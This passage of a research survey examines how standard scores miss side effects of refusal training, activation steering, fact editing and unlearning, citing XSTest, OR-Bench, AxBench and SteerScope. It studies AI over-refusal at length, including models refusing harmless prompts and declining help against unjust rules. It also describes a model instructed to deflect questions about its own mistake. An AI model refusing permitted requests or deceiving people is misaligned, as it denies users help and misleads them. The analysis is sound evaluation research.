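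With only 21 models, the audit can't rule out a moderate trade-off, though it does make a near-perfect one implausible, at least for models of this kind. By the usual formula, its result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. Several models gave almost no unsafe answers, which left little variation to correlate. The audit's two judge models also agreed well on over-refusal but differed substantially on which answers were unsafe.

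### Two hundred examples: cure or training to the test?

An obvious remedy is to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in the training data. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* tested this after its own method, which trains a model to break off and refuse at any point in a reply, had made over-refusal much worse. With Llama-3-70B, the method raised the over-refusal rate on XSTest from 18.8% under ordinary refusal training to 64.0%. The average score on tests of maths, knowledge and general helpfulness fell only from 81.9 to 81.4, so it did not reveal the problem.

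The researchers then added 200 XSTest prompts to the training data, and over-refusal fell to 18.0%. Safety declined slightly, as the success rate of adversarial prompts rose from 8.8% to 13.2%.

They measured the 18.0% refusal rate on XSTest prompts left out of training, so the model had not just memorised the answers. But the training and test prompts came from the same small, hand-written set and shared its ten types. If all 200 training prompts were safe, only 50 safe prompts remained for the test, and 18.0% means nine refusals. The true rate for such prompts could then be from about 10% to 31%. Chance cannot explain the fall from 64.0%, but the result shows only that the model learned to answer the kinds of question found in XSTest. The researchers would need prompts from another source, such as OR-Bench, to find out whether it had learned something broader.

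Other evidence suggests that over-refusal can be reduced more generally. Meta built a dataset of borderline prompts for training Llama 3. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the refusal rate fell from 96.0% for Llama-2-70B to 37.7% for Llama-3-70B and 3.0% for Llama-3.1-70B. But Meta changed much else between these models, and Cui and colleagues attribute part of the fall to a greater willingness to answer harmful prompts. Kim and Kim provide clearer evidence because they changed only the wording of the refusals and added no prompts from XSTest, so their improvement can't come from training to the test.

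### Requests to break a bad rule

XSTest and OR-Bench count a refusal as a mistake only if the request is safe. Pattison and colleagues studied requests that do involve breaking a rule, but one that is unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed without authority. For example, a tenant might ask how to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families. They call it blind refusal when a model turns down such requests regardless of whether the rule deserves to be followed.

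Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,290 cases, which varied the reason for breaking the rule and the authority behind it, from governments to landlords and employers. Checks run by models removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule, or where the user's plan gave an independent reason to refuse, such as forgery. Some cases involved a just rule, as a control.

The researchers tested the cases on 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade a defective rule, and they engaged with the reason the rule was defective in 57.5% of cases. Even if they engaged with the reason every time they helped, they also engaged with it but did not help in at least 32% of all cases.

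These refusals are less clearly errors than refusals of XSTest's prompts. The model has only the user's account of the rule, and a developer may not want it to decide which authorities are legitimate. Some replies that withheld the requested help may have been useful in other ways. The researchers designed the prompts so that a model had to either help the user evade the rule or decline, and they excluded requests for help with a complaint or legal challenge. The 75.4% figure alone also doesn't show that the refusals were blind to the rule's merits, because a model that refused even more often when the rule was just would be taking those merits into account to some extent.

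### Answers that are wrong

A model can also answer a sensitive question incorrectly. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate. This was reasonable for a test of refusals, but it means a model's XSTest score can improve even if all its new answers are false.

In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about demographic groups and asked whether answering each one correctly required recognising a real difference between the groups. The answer is yes if a Catholic diocese asks whether it may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, and no if a manager asks whether to consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer.

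Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 39.0% of 1,624 such questions correctly. It refused or hedged without giving a usable answer on another 26.8%, and answered the remaining 34.2% incorrectly. A refusal rate would therefore have missed more than half of its failures.

Most of this model's errors came from treating groups differently when it should have treated them alike, although Pan and colleagues describe the problem as identity-blindness, which means treating groups alike when a difference matters. The model answered yes to 88.6% of the questions, when the correct share was 50.2%, and it was right on only 11.3% of the questions where groups should be treated alike. The study also doesn't compare the model with a version without safety training, so it can't show that safety training caused the errors.

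After training on explanations from a stronger model, the model made better yes-or-no decisions but sometimes gave more harmful reasons for them, which a score based only on the decisions could miss. In the diocese example, it correctly answered yes but claimed that Catholics had superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues found such cases by comparing explanations from before and after training, then trained the model on safer explanations. Accuracy rose to 68.8%, and the number of explanations that had become more harmful fell by 72.6%.

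### Errors in labelling refusals

All of these rates depend on what counts as a refusal. Searching replies for stock phrases is easy but unreliable. In the XSTest study, this method counted GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". GPT-4, used as a judge, undercounted refusals. It classified 36.0% of the replies to safe prompts from Llama 2 with its original system prompt as full or partial refusals, compared with 59.6% by hand, and missed most of the partial ones. Both automatic methods still identified the same models as the most and least prone to over-refusal.

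Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) ran a much larger check in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and a small Google model labelled the refusals. Three people then read a random sample of 500 responses labelled as refusals. By majority vote, 136 (27.2%) contained a substantive answer. These responses typically stated that the model could not give an opinion but then gave one, for example by adding that if it had to estimate, it would say 3.

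The researchers also wrote an automatic screen for such cases. When it flagged a reply in the sample as probably mislabelled, the human majority agreed 89.1% of the time. The screen flagged 79,818 (36.5%) of all 218,901 labelled refusals, but only 27.6% of those in the sample. A random sample of 500 would rarely differ this much by chance, so the sample may not represent the whole set well.

Correcting the labels changed the study's main conclusions only slightly. For example, models still refused sensitive questions more often than benign ones, but the average difference fell from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points, and the number of models that showed it fell from 21 to 19. The mislabelled replies probably included answers to both kinds of question, so the errors partly cancelled out.

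Zahraei and colleagues also conclude that models often hold back an answer they could have given, which they call the alignment veto. When a model refused one of 29 sensitive questions, the researchers looked at the probabilities it assigned to the possible survey answers. On average, these were closer to real public opinion than the answers models gave when they did not refuse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap grew from 0.025 to 0.030 after the correction. A broader set of 222 questions showed no gap before or after the correction, so the finding may apply only to a narrow range of topics.

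Scores for individual models were much less reliable. For FANAR-1.9B, an Arabic-language model that tends to give long, hedged replies, the extra refusals on sensitive questions fell from 20.5 points under the original labels to 1.9 under the new ones. For Aya-Expanse-8B, they fell from 27.3 to 11.6. Anyone using the original labels to choose between models could have rejected FANAR for extra refusals that were mostly labeling errors.

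### How much over-refusal to accept

Röttger and colleagues consider some over-refusal acceptable if it makes a model significantly safer on unsafe prompts, because refusing a safe prompt makes the model less helpful but does not obviously cause harm. For example, a company might accept that its model won't invent a social security number for James Bond if this caution also protects real people's data.

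This argument works only when the extra refusals make the model safer. Airavata's added little safety, and Kim and Kim greatly reduced over-refusal with only a small rise in harmful compliance. A developer also has to measure over-refusal to know how much it inconveniences users.

Refusals of harmless requests may affect some groups more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of benign prompts in a test about demographic groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. When a user told a related model, Llama-3-8B, that they were proud to be Jewish, it declined to produce anything discriminatory.

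Some researchers now try to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained search assistants with a penalty for unsafe replies and a helpfulness score from 1 to 4 for safe ones. They say this follows the approach OpenAI took with GPT-5. This training rewards an assistant more for offering safe alternatives or general legal information than for a bare "I can't help with that", whereas a refusal rate would credit both equally. *Health-ORSC-Bench*, a benchmark from Zhang, Huang and colleagues, likewise measures how useful a model's safe guidance is on borderline medical questions.

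## Steering: concept and fluency scores that miss changes in other behaviour

Steering adds a vector to a language model's activations to change a chosen concept or behaviour. It tends to change other behaviour too, because the model uses the same activations for everything else it does. AxBench, a benchmark adopted by several later studies, scores whether a reply shows the concept, stays on topic and reads fluently. A steered model can score well on all three while becoming less truthful, more biased or more likely to answer harmful requests.

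### How steering works

The simplest way to find a steering direction is to compare two sets of texts. Suppose a developer wants a model to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, take 72 replies that mention such a concept and 72 that don't, run them all through the model and record the activations in one layer. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

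w = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on texts without it)

They rescale w to a length of 1. While the model writes a reply, they add a multiple of w to the activations at each token:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the vector that the layer would normally pass on and α is the steering strength. If activations had only two numbers, they might average (3, 1) on texts with the concept and (1, 1) on the others. The difference is (2, 0), so w is (1, 0), and a strength of 4 turns an activation of (0.5, 2) into (4.5, 2). A negative strength pushes the model away from the concept.

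Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, uses matched pairs of texts instead. Both texts contain the same question, but only one ends with an answer that shows the behaviour. For sycophancy, one answer agrees with the user's opinion and the other does not. The vector is the average difference between the paired activations. Sharing the question removes most differences of topic, but any other difference between the answers stays in the vector. If the agreeable answers were also shorter, the vector would push the model towards short replies.

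Stronger steering usually makes the concept more prominent, but Wu and colleagues found that it also made replies less relevant to the user's instruction, whichever steering method they used. When they steered in later layers, the concept grew steadily more prominent as strength rose, but in earlier layers it peaked and then faded.

Basic steering methods also add their vector to every input, including those unrelated to the target, so side effects are a typical failure of steering.

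### The AxBench score

Wu and colleagues steered two of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, towards 500 concepts. For each concept they gave the model ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept (C), how closely it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

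score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0

A reply rated 2, 1 and 2 has a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, while an ordinary average would give 1.67. The difference is greatest when one rating is 0. A fluent, relevant reply that never mentions the bridge would average 1.33 but score 0.

Wu and colleagues also used this score to choose the steering strength. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths, picked the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half. This split guards against a strength that did well by luck, but they could still pick one that damages behaviour outside the three ratings, because the score doesn't measure that damage.

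On this test, prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.543 for the best steering method and 0.239 for the difference in means.

The judge is instructed to rate relevance only by whether the reply is on topic, and to ignore whether it is informative when rating fluency. It never checks whether a reply is true. Suppose a user asks a model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge why the Earth has seasons. The model answers, in good English, that summer comes when the Earth moves closer to the sun, and adds that summer is when fog covers the Golden Gate Bridge. The reply could get three ratings of 2 and a perfect score, even if the unsteered model would have explained the seasons correctly.

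A judge with different instructions could find that error in the same reply. Detecting changes in refusal or social bias would mostly require different prompts, because few everyday instructions call for a refusal or a judgement about a demographic group. A steered model that refused ordinary instructions would lose points for leaving out the concept, but one that had started answering harmful requests would not. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, a study of 67 behaviours, cites several papers in which steering towards something benign, such as compliance or an output style, weakened safety behaviour.

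The judge is about as reliable as a person on the qualities it rates. Five people each rated 30 steered replies, and their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's.

### SteerScope's wider tests

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang et al., October 2026) introduced SteerScope, which applies 15 metrics to 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison. One metric is the concept rating, and three measure how well results carry over to other languages and how much they depend on the training data. The other eleven measure side effects. Two are AxBench's ratings of relevance and fluency, and nine cover knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following exact instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones.

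One of the strongest methods was A-PSR, from a family that Heyman and Vandeputte introduced in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). It learns to reproduce a prompt's effect on the model's activations and varies the steering strength from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their methods compare favourably with prompting on AxBench, although prompting remains better at conveying complex instructions.

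Yang and colleagues also found that A-PSR beat prompting on an AxBench-style score. These are the changes from the unsteered model on 50 concepts, with every measure on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Measure | Prompting, 2B | A-PSR, 2B | Prompting, 9B | A-PSR, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench-style score | +0.84 | +0.95 | +1.03 | +1.18 |
| Concept | +0.96 | +1.31 | +1.08 | +1.41 |
| Relevance | −0.11 | −0.48 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
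| Fluency | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

A-PSR has a higher overall score than prompting but does worse on two of the three ratings that make up the score. On both models it lowers relevance more than four times as much as prompting does, but its larger gain on the concept more than offsets this. So the harmonic mean can hide a side effect even when one of its ratings measures that effect.

A-PSR looks worse on the eleven side-effect metrics. Across all the concepts, it raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, but the eleven metrics worsened by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges. Any activation steering method that brought out the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger average side effects.

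This doesn't make prompting the better choice for every purpose. A-PSR can bring out a concept more strongly than the prompts did, and a developer may accept the side effects. Some side effects are improvements. At low strengths, steering towards certain concepts slightly raised the smaller model's score on the MMLU exam. The gain disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, so it depended on the vector's direction and wasn't a general effect of small disturbances.

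### What the average of eleven metrics hides

Yang and colleagues combine the eleven metrics by dividing each one's loss by its range and taking an unweighted average. A metric that goes from perfect to worst possible therefore adds only 1/11, or 0.09, to the average. If steering changed a model from refusing every harmful request to answering all of them, and changed nothing else, its average side effects would be lower than A-PSR's.

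Increases and decreases can also cancel out in an average. A vector that makes a model more compliant should lead it to answer more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. If the rate of answering harmful requests rises by 30 points and the rate of refusing harmless ones falls by 30, together they add nothing to the average.

Dividing by the full range makes some kinds of damage look small. The truthfulness test offers two answers to each question, so guessing scores about 50%. A model that fell from 60% to that level would have lost all the ability the test can detect, but this would raise the average by less than 0.01.

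The weights also depend on how many tests happen to cover each area. Under SteerScope's grouping, safety and reliability get five of the eleven shares, task ability gets five and language quality gets one.

Yang and colleagues tested whether their main result depended on weighting the metrics equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often some other method beat prompting on both the concept rating and average side effects. When every set of weights was equally likely, this happened in less than 0.2% of draws on either model. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, it happened in 11.4% of draws on the smaller model and 7.9% on the larger one.

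The comparison with prompting is therefore fairly secure, though a developer who cares about only one or two metrics might reach a different conclusion. The individual metrics ranked the methods differently, and the ranking by refusals of harmless requests had little or even negative correlation with most of the others. An average of 0.12 doesn't show which behaviour changed, and reweighting the metrics doesn't help. A developer needs the separate results for that.

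### Prompts in other languages

The choice of prompts can hide side effects even from the ratings that AxBench does use. Yang and colleagues built their steering methods from one set of training data, then tested them on matching instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, which allows for a judge that is harsher in some languages than in others. These are four of the results for the smaller model, again on scales from 0 to 2:

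| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept. Like the difference in means, it was just as effective in the other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance it caused more than doubled. A developer who tested only in English, or who tracked only the concept rating in every language, would have missed this increase.

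Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, though for one of them, full fine-tuning, the difference was only 0.001. On the larger model, the loss grew for 14 of 15 methods. These include prompting and fine-tuning, so the problem is not limited to activation steering.

### Choosing a strength under a capability limit

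A developer can decide in advance how much ability the model may lose, instead of choosing the strength with the best overall score. Raj (2026) tested this approach in *How Far Can You Steer?*, using CAA on four models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Raj steered each model towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, which gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

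Raj first chose the layer where steering had the most effect on the behaviour, then tried different strengths there. For each strength α, Raj measured the change in accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, the science test ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. A strength was acceptable if

min over the three benchmarks of L(α) ≥ −ε

where L is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change and ε is the limit, set at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the acceptable strengths, Raj took the one with the largest effect on the behaviour. If no useful strength was acceptable, the model stayed unsteered.

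After fixing these choices, Raj repeated the measurements on new questions. A setting passed if the change in behaviour was still clearly in the right direction and all three benchmarks stayed within the limit.

| Limit | Combinations steered, out of 56 | Kept the change in behaviour | Kept ability within the limit | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
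| 5 points | 56 | not reported | not reported | 43 (76.8%) |

Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones, so its effect on behaviour held up well. The capability results held up less well, especially at the strictest limit. Some steering strengths that had met this limit failed to meet it on a fresh sample, probably because they had first met it partly by luck.

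Benchmark size also affects the pass rate, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 10% of a model's answers on 1,500 questions, correcting half of them and making the other half wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the interval is about −1.6 points, so the setting fails the 1-point limit. A low pass rate on benchmarks of this size therefore doesn't prove that the models lost ability.

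The 3-point limit protected only the three benchmarks Raj measured, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, still fell by an average of 10.24 points. This may be partly because models have to write out their solutions to GSM8K problems, whereas the protected benchmarks only ask them to choose between fixed answers. The GSM8K test used 64 questions, so each one is worth 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 combinations individually showed a clear loss.

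Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose, by 6.63% on average. The increase tended to be larger when the steering vector was longer relative to the model's usual activations, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

Developers who use one benchmark to choose the steering strength need a different one to check for damage. Raj rejected any strength that clearly hurt MMLU scores, so the remaining settings were bound to look acceptable on MMLU, even if they hurt performance in mathematics.

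The behavioural tests also relied on fixed choices, and the results carried over unevenly to free writing. A language model rated replies from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. Steering changed sycophancy as intended, lowering the rating from 2.29 to 1.35 or raising it to 2.77. But the hallucination rating rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one reply had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj left these out, so the ratings exclude some of the most obvious damage.

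### Comparing a vector with random ones

A vector might change a behaviour score simply by disturbing the model. To rule this out, researchers compare it with random vectors, usually of the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, argue that length is the wrong thing to match, because a model is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small vector αv, the KL divergence it causes on unrelated prompts is roughly

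½ · α² · vᵀFv

where F is a matrix that describes how strongly the model's output responds to a small push in each direction. If vᵀFv is 1 for one vector and 9 for another of the same length, the second causes nine times as much divergence. To make the comparison fair, a researcher would have to apply it at a third of the strength.

Raj followed this advice and tried to bring the KL divergence of random vectors, on prompts about other behaviours, within 10% of the real vector's. This worked for 94.7% of them. The real vectors changed the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the matched random ones averaged 0.014 or less in each of the four models. A general disturbance of the same size therefore doesn't explain the effect.

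Another common control keeps the same pairs of examples but randomly swaps the positive and negative text in about half of them before averaging. The resulting vector often still contains the behaviour that the swaps were meant to remove. In the extreme case where every pair differs in exactly the same direction, swapping only reverses some of the differences. Unless these cancel exactly, their average still lies along the original direction, and rescaling it to full length restores the original vector or its opposite.

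Luo and colleagues measured the problem in Qwen3-14B, using a vector meant to reduce sycophancy. A quarter of 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Four had a larger effect on the behaviour than the real vector, all with similarities above 0.8. Because these four were so similar to the real vector, their larger effects are weak evidence against it.

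These controls test whether a particular direction causes the intended change, but not whether other behaviour stayed the same. Raj's vectors clearly outperformed the random ones, and the models still got worse at maths.

### When MMLU does show the damage

A general benchmark can reveal harm that a fluency score misses. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and instructed it to deflect questions about the mistake. They then steered the model towards honesty. A judge rated honesty and coherence from 0 to 100, with coherence covering fluency, structure and grammar. They chose the settings that gave the most honesty while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of a model instructed to be honest.

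They compared three methods. One adds the same vector to every token's activation. The other two use a classifier that draws a boundary between honest and dishonest activations, and they change only the activations on the dishonest side. The target method moves these to a fixed point among the honest activations, while the mirror method moves each one in proportion to its distance from the boundary.

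| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Same vector for every token | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Target method | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Mirror method | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |

The honestly instructed model scored 95 for coherence, so the cut-off was 85.5 and all three methods passed. The target method also had the best honesty score. A developer who looked only at coherence and honesty would probably have chosen it, even though it lost 16 points on MMLU.

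This happened because, in this model, activations for neutral text such as exam questions often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the target method steered them as if they were lies. Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 10 and a neutral token is at −0.5. The target method moves the token by 10.5, even though it was almost on the honest side. The mirror method, at the strength chosen here, moves it by only 4. On Qwen3.6-27B, however, the target method preserved general ability under the same kind of steering.

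The MMLU score changed because the method was altering ordinary text, which is what MMLU consists of. The benchmark is a reasonable check for that kind of broad damage, but it would be much less useful for detecting a vector that changed how the model handled harmful requests without affecting its answers to exam questions.

Herbster and colleagues also had the model play Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the other players, called crewmates. When they steered the impostors towards honesty, the crewmates' win rate rose from about 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method. They attribute the rise to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces ability. But the target method had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the extra wins with that method may have come from impostors being less capable, not just more honest.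 The mirror method's result is better evidence that honesty raised the win rate.

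## Why these scores were blind: what the cases share and where they differ

In each case, a developer changed one thing in a model, a standard score stayed near its normal value, and a different test later showed that something else had gone wrong. The scores missed these failures for various reasons, but most were choices someone made when designing the test rather than limits on what anyone could have measured.

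| Intervention | Standard score | Missed failure | Reason for the miss | Test that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact editing | CounterFact contrast score | Changed answers about other subjects | Prompts rarely mention the edited subject; only two answers count | CounterFact+; comparison with the unedited model |
| Fact editing | ZsRE token score | Changed answers to unrelated questions | Comparison with an answer key | Comparison with the unedited model |
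| Fact editing | Average locality | Single edits that ruin a model | Few, short questions per edit; averaging over thousands of edits | Perplexity and general benchmarks |
| Fact editing | Teacher-forced accuracy | Wrong or rambling replies | The test supplies correct tokens and ends the reply | Free generation |
| Fact editing | Success right after the edit | Edits lost in later fine-tuning | The test comes too early | The same test after fine-tuning |
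| Unlearning | Separate forget and retain questions | Failure on questions that touch both | No mixed questions | Two questions in one prompt |
| Unlearning | Word overlap with the original answer | Facts that survive in other words | Comparison with one fixed wording | Ratings of meaning |
| Unlearning | Forget score at full precision | Knowledge that returns after rounding | The test comes too early | The same test at 4 bits |
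| Refusal training | Correct refusal rate and general benchmarks | Refusals of harmless requests | No harmless requests that look harmful; training rewards the same refusals | XSTest and OR-Bench |
| Steering | AxBench score | Less truthful, more biased or unsafe replies | Everyday prompts; no rating for truth or safety | SteerScope |

When a single edit ruined a model, the cause was usually a coding error rather than the editing method itself, but the locality score still missed the damage.

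### What made the scores blind

Many of the tests, including CounterFact, the unlearning benchmarks and the usual checks on refusal training, left out the kinds of questions that would have exposed the damage. Comparing the answers more carefully does not always make up for this. For CounterFact+, in 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the original and edited models, which Liu and colleagues proposed doing more than two years later. On CounterFact's original prompts, MEMIT caused the least divergence of the three methods they tried on GPT-J, less than a third as much as fine-tuning, so someone using this measure with those prompts would still have picked MEMIT. When they put the edited statement in front of the prompts, MEMIT's divergence was nearly 11 times as high and almost twice that of fine-tuning.

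Liu and colleagues did find large divergence on CounterFact's original prompts, but they wrote 2,000 facts into a model at once. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made one edit at a time. The damage may stay close to the edited subject after a single edit but spread after thousands.

Other tests record too little of the answer. After the edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, the small GPT-2 model also gave more weight to related words such as "Vatican". Comparing only "Paris" with "Rome" does not measure this change. Refusal tests usually sort replies into refusals and answers. Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary", because a model can respond without either refusing or giving the harmful answer.

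Scoring locality against an answer key creates a different problem, because changing the model can raise the score. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an editing method that learns which layers to alter for each fact. After 8,000 edits, Llama-3-8B had a locality score of 48.4 on ZsRE, compared with 38.6 before editing. The unedited model already matches itself perfectly, so the 9.8-point gain can't be better locality.

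Some tests cover only one change or one setting. ROME looked good on single edits but failed over long sequences of edits. In steering, Yang and colleagues criticise FaithSteer-BENCH, a benchmark of reliability in deployment, for evaluating each method at one setting. Their own SteerScope varies the steering strength when measuring side effects, but keeps it fixed for the tests in other languages.

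It also matters when the score is measured. Fine-tuning can erase edits, rounding can restore forgotten knowledge, and further edits can undo earlier ones. In *MuEdit*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) edited a model in five areas in turn, including general facts, safety and sentiment. With AlphaEdit, success on 500 ZsRE facts was 98.9% right after the edits to those facts. At the end of the sequence, it was 30.1% in the default order and 55.1% in an order chosen to reduce conflict between the areas.

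Averages can hide a severe harm that is rare, like the single edits that ruin a model, or confined to one subject, like the loss of virology knowledge after unlearning. An average over different kinds of harm, such as SteerScope's eleven side effects, also depends on how each is weighted.

Finally, a test can measure the same thing the method was trained to optimise. HiEdit's training penalises KL divergence on unrelated inputs, but it compares the model only with its state just before the latest edit. Suppose each edit changed the answers to a random 1 in 10,000 unrelated questions. A test that made the same comparison would find almost no change, yet after 8,000 edits about 55% of the answers would have changed at least once.

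Several scores in the table were blind for more than one of these reasons. CounterFact has badly placed prompts and counts only two answers. AxBench uses everyday prompts, doesn't rate truth or safety, and uses a steering strength chosen to maximise the score. Fixing one weakness doesn't fix the others. For example, CounterFact+ still compares only two answers unless the tester also uses KL divergence. The rounding and fine-tuning cases are simpler, because the same test finds the failure if someone runs it later.

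### Structural and incidental blindness

For a developer who has both the original and the changed model, most rows of the table are incidental in Bajaj's sense, because an available measure could have shown the failure. Some of the missing tests also took little work. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues ran their first experiments at a hackathon and built their evaluation code directly on MEMIT's. In a collection of incidents with deployed AI systems, Bajaj likewise classes most of the evaluation, drift and integration failures as incidental.

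Some cases are harder to classify. The blindness to failures on mixed questions fits "incidental" better than "structural", because anyone who can run the benchmark can also put two questions into one prompt. It would be structural if replies to separate forget and retain questions were the only available signal.

When a developer tests an edit that later fine-tuning will erase, the failure has not happened yet. If the developer knows roughly what training will follow, they can fine-tune a copy and check, so the score's blindness is incidental. A company that publishes a model's weights does not know what other people will train it on and can't try every possibility, so the blindness is partly structural. Rounding is easier to check for because developers use a few common schemes and can test each one.

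The claim that a model has completely lost some dangerous knowledge is the best candidate for structural blindness. A tester can show that the knowledge survived by recovering it, so missing it because nobody ran a known recovery test is incidental blindness. But to show that the model matches one that never saw the data, the tester needs such a model, and WMDP doesn't have one. Even if many recovery attempts fail, another method might succeed.

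Scoring a model's refusals of requests to break unjust rules also requires an outside signal. The replies show what the model did, but someone has to judge whether the rule should be obeyed.

### Blindness and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. It describes a score that worked until someone optimised it, whereas a blind score may never have been able to show the failure. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the score would have shown the failure in a model that nobody had tuned to do well on it.

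Bajaj counts both as evaluation blindness. One of the paper's examples is the reward model, a network that predicts which replies people will prefer and is used to guide another model's training. Bajaj cites Gao and colleagues, who found that a model trained far enough from its starting point could score highly with the reward model while people's ratings got worse. This is Goodhart's law, since the predictions were a usable guide before that point.

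Some cases in the table show that a score can be blind even when nobody has optimised for it. The contrast score hardly moved on Llama-3 when Liu and colleagues varied MEMIT's preservation strength, though they were not tuning the models for that score. Teacher forcing also hides rambling replies, whether or not anyone has optimised the score.

The result for the unlearning method SURE is closer to a pure case of Goodhart's law. Questions from a Harry Potter fan wiki were a reasonable check on what a model had kept after unlearning, until SURE trained heavily on that wiki. The score then rose while the model's general knowledge fell.

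The correct refusal rate used in refusal training was blind from the start to refusals of harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Training then pushes models towards refusing, which makes this failure more common. Newer tests can also become targets, and Cui and colleagues plan to keep updating OR-Bench so that models do not overfit to it.

Steering shows both too, since researchers choose the steering strength using an AxBench score that never measured truth or safety. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method this way for their language and training-data tests, and they acknowledge that this may make their results somewhat optimistic.

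### What editing papers reported in 2026

Three editing papers from 2026 still rely on familiar locality scores, though each adds other tests:

| Source | Locality score | Additional tests |
|---|---|---|
| *SCAN*, March | Whether the top answer matches the original model's | Six general benchmarks, through 3,000 edits |
| Wang and colleagues (HiEdit), April | Contrast score on CounterFact; answer key on ZsRE | A stricter CounterFact score; survival of early edits; six general tests, through 20,000 edits |
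| Liang and colleagues (MuEdit), November | Answer key | All scores after edits in five areas; summarisation and open questions |

*SCAN* avoids the answer-key problem by comparing the edited model with the original. But its method applies an edit only when a prompt activates enough of the same internal features as the edited fact. On most other prompts the edit is off, so high locality and steady benchmark scores may mainly show that this trigger works.

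MuEdit's results are harder to interpret because its main table has no row for the unedited model. MuEdit reports a ZsRE locality of 63.2% for its own method. The unedited Llama-3-8B scored 38.6% in the HiEdit study, so either the two tests differ or editing raised the score.

The contrast score is still common. Huang and colleagues call it part of "the standard protocol", *MetaKE* (2026) calls the comparison "common practice", and Zhang and colleagues, in their work on collapse after many edits, define it "in line with prior work". *MoEEdit* (2026) also uses it. *AlphaEdit* (2024), a baseline in several of these papers, had already presented it as "following previous work". These papers aren't a random sample, so they don't show what share of the field still uses the score.

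### Why the old scores persist

Comparability with earlier results is not a strong reason to keep an old score. *HiEdit* ran ten competing methods itself, so it could have applied any score to all of them. Results from different papers are often not comparable anyway. For example, *HiEdit*'s main test makes 8,000 edits one at a time, while *SCAN* makes 1,000, in batches of 100 for methods that allow it.

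The papers don't even use the names of scores consistently. Liang and colleagues use "specificity" for the success of the edit, which most other papers call efficacy. In *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, a higher neighbourhood score means more damage, whereas on CounterFact it means less. A reader who compared scores by name could conclude the opposite of what the results show.

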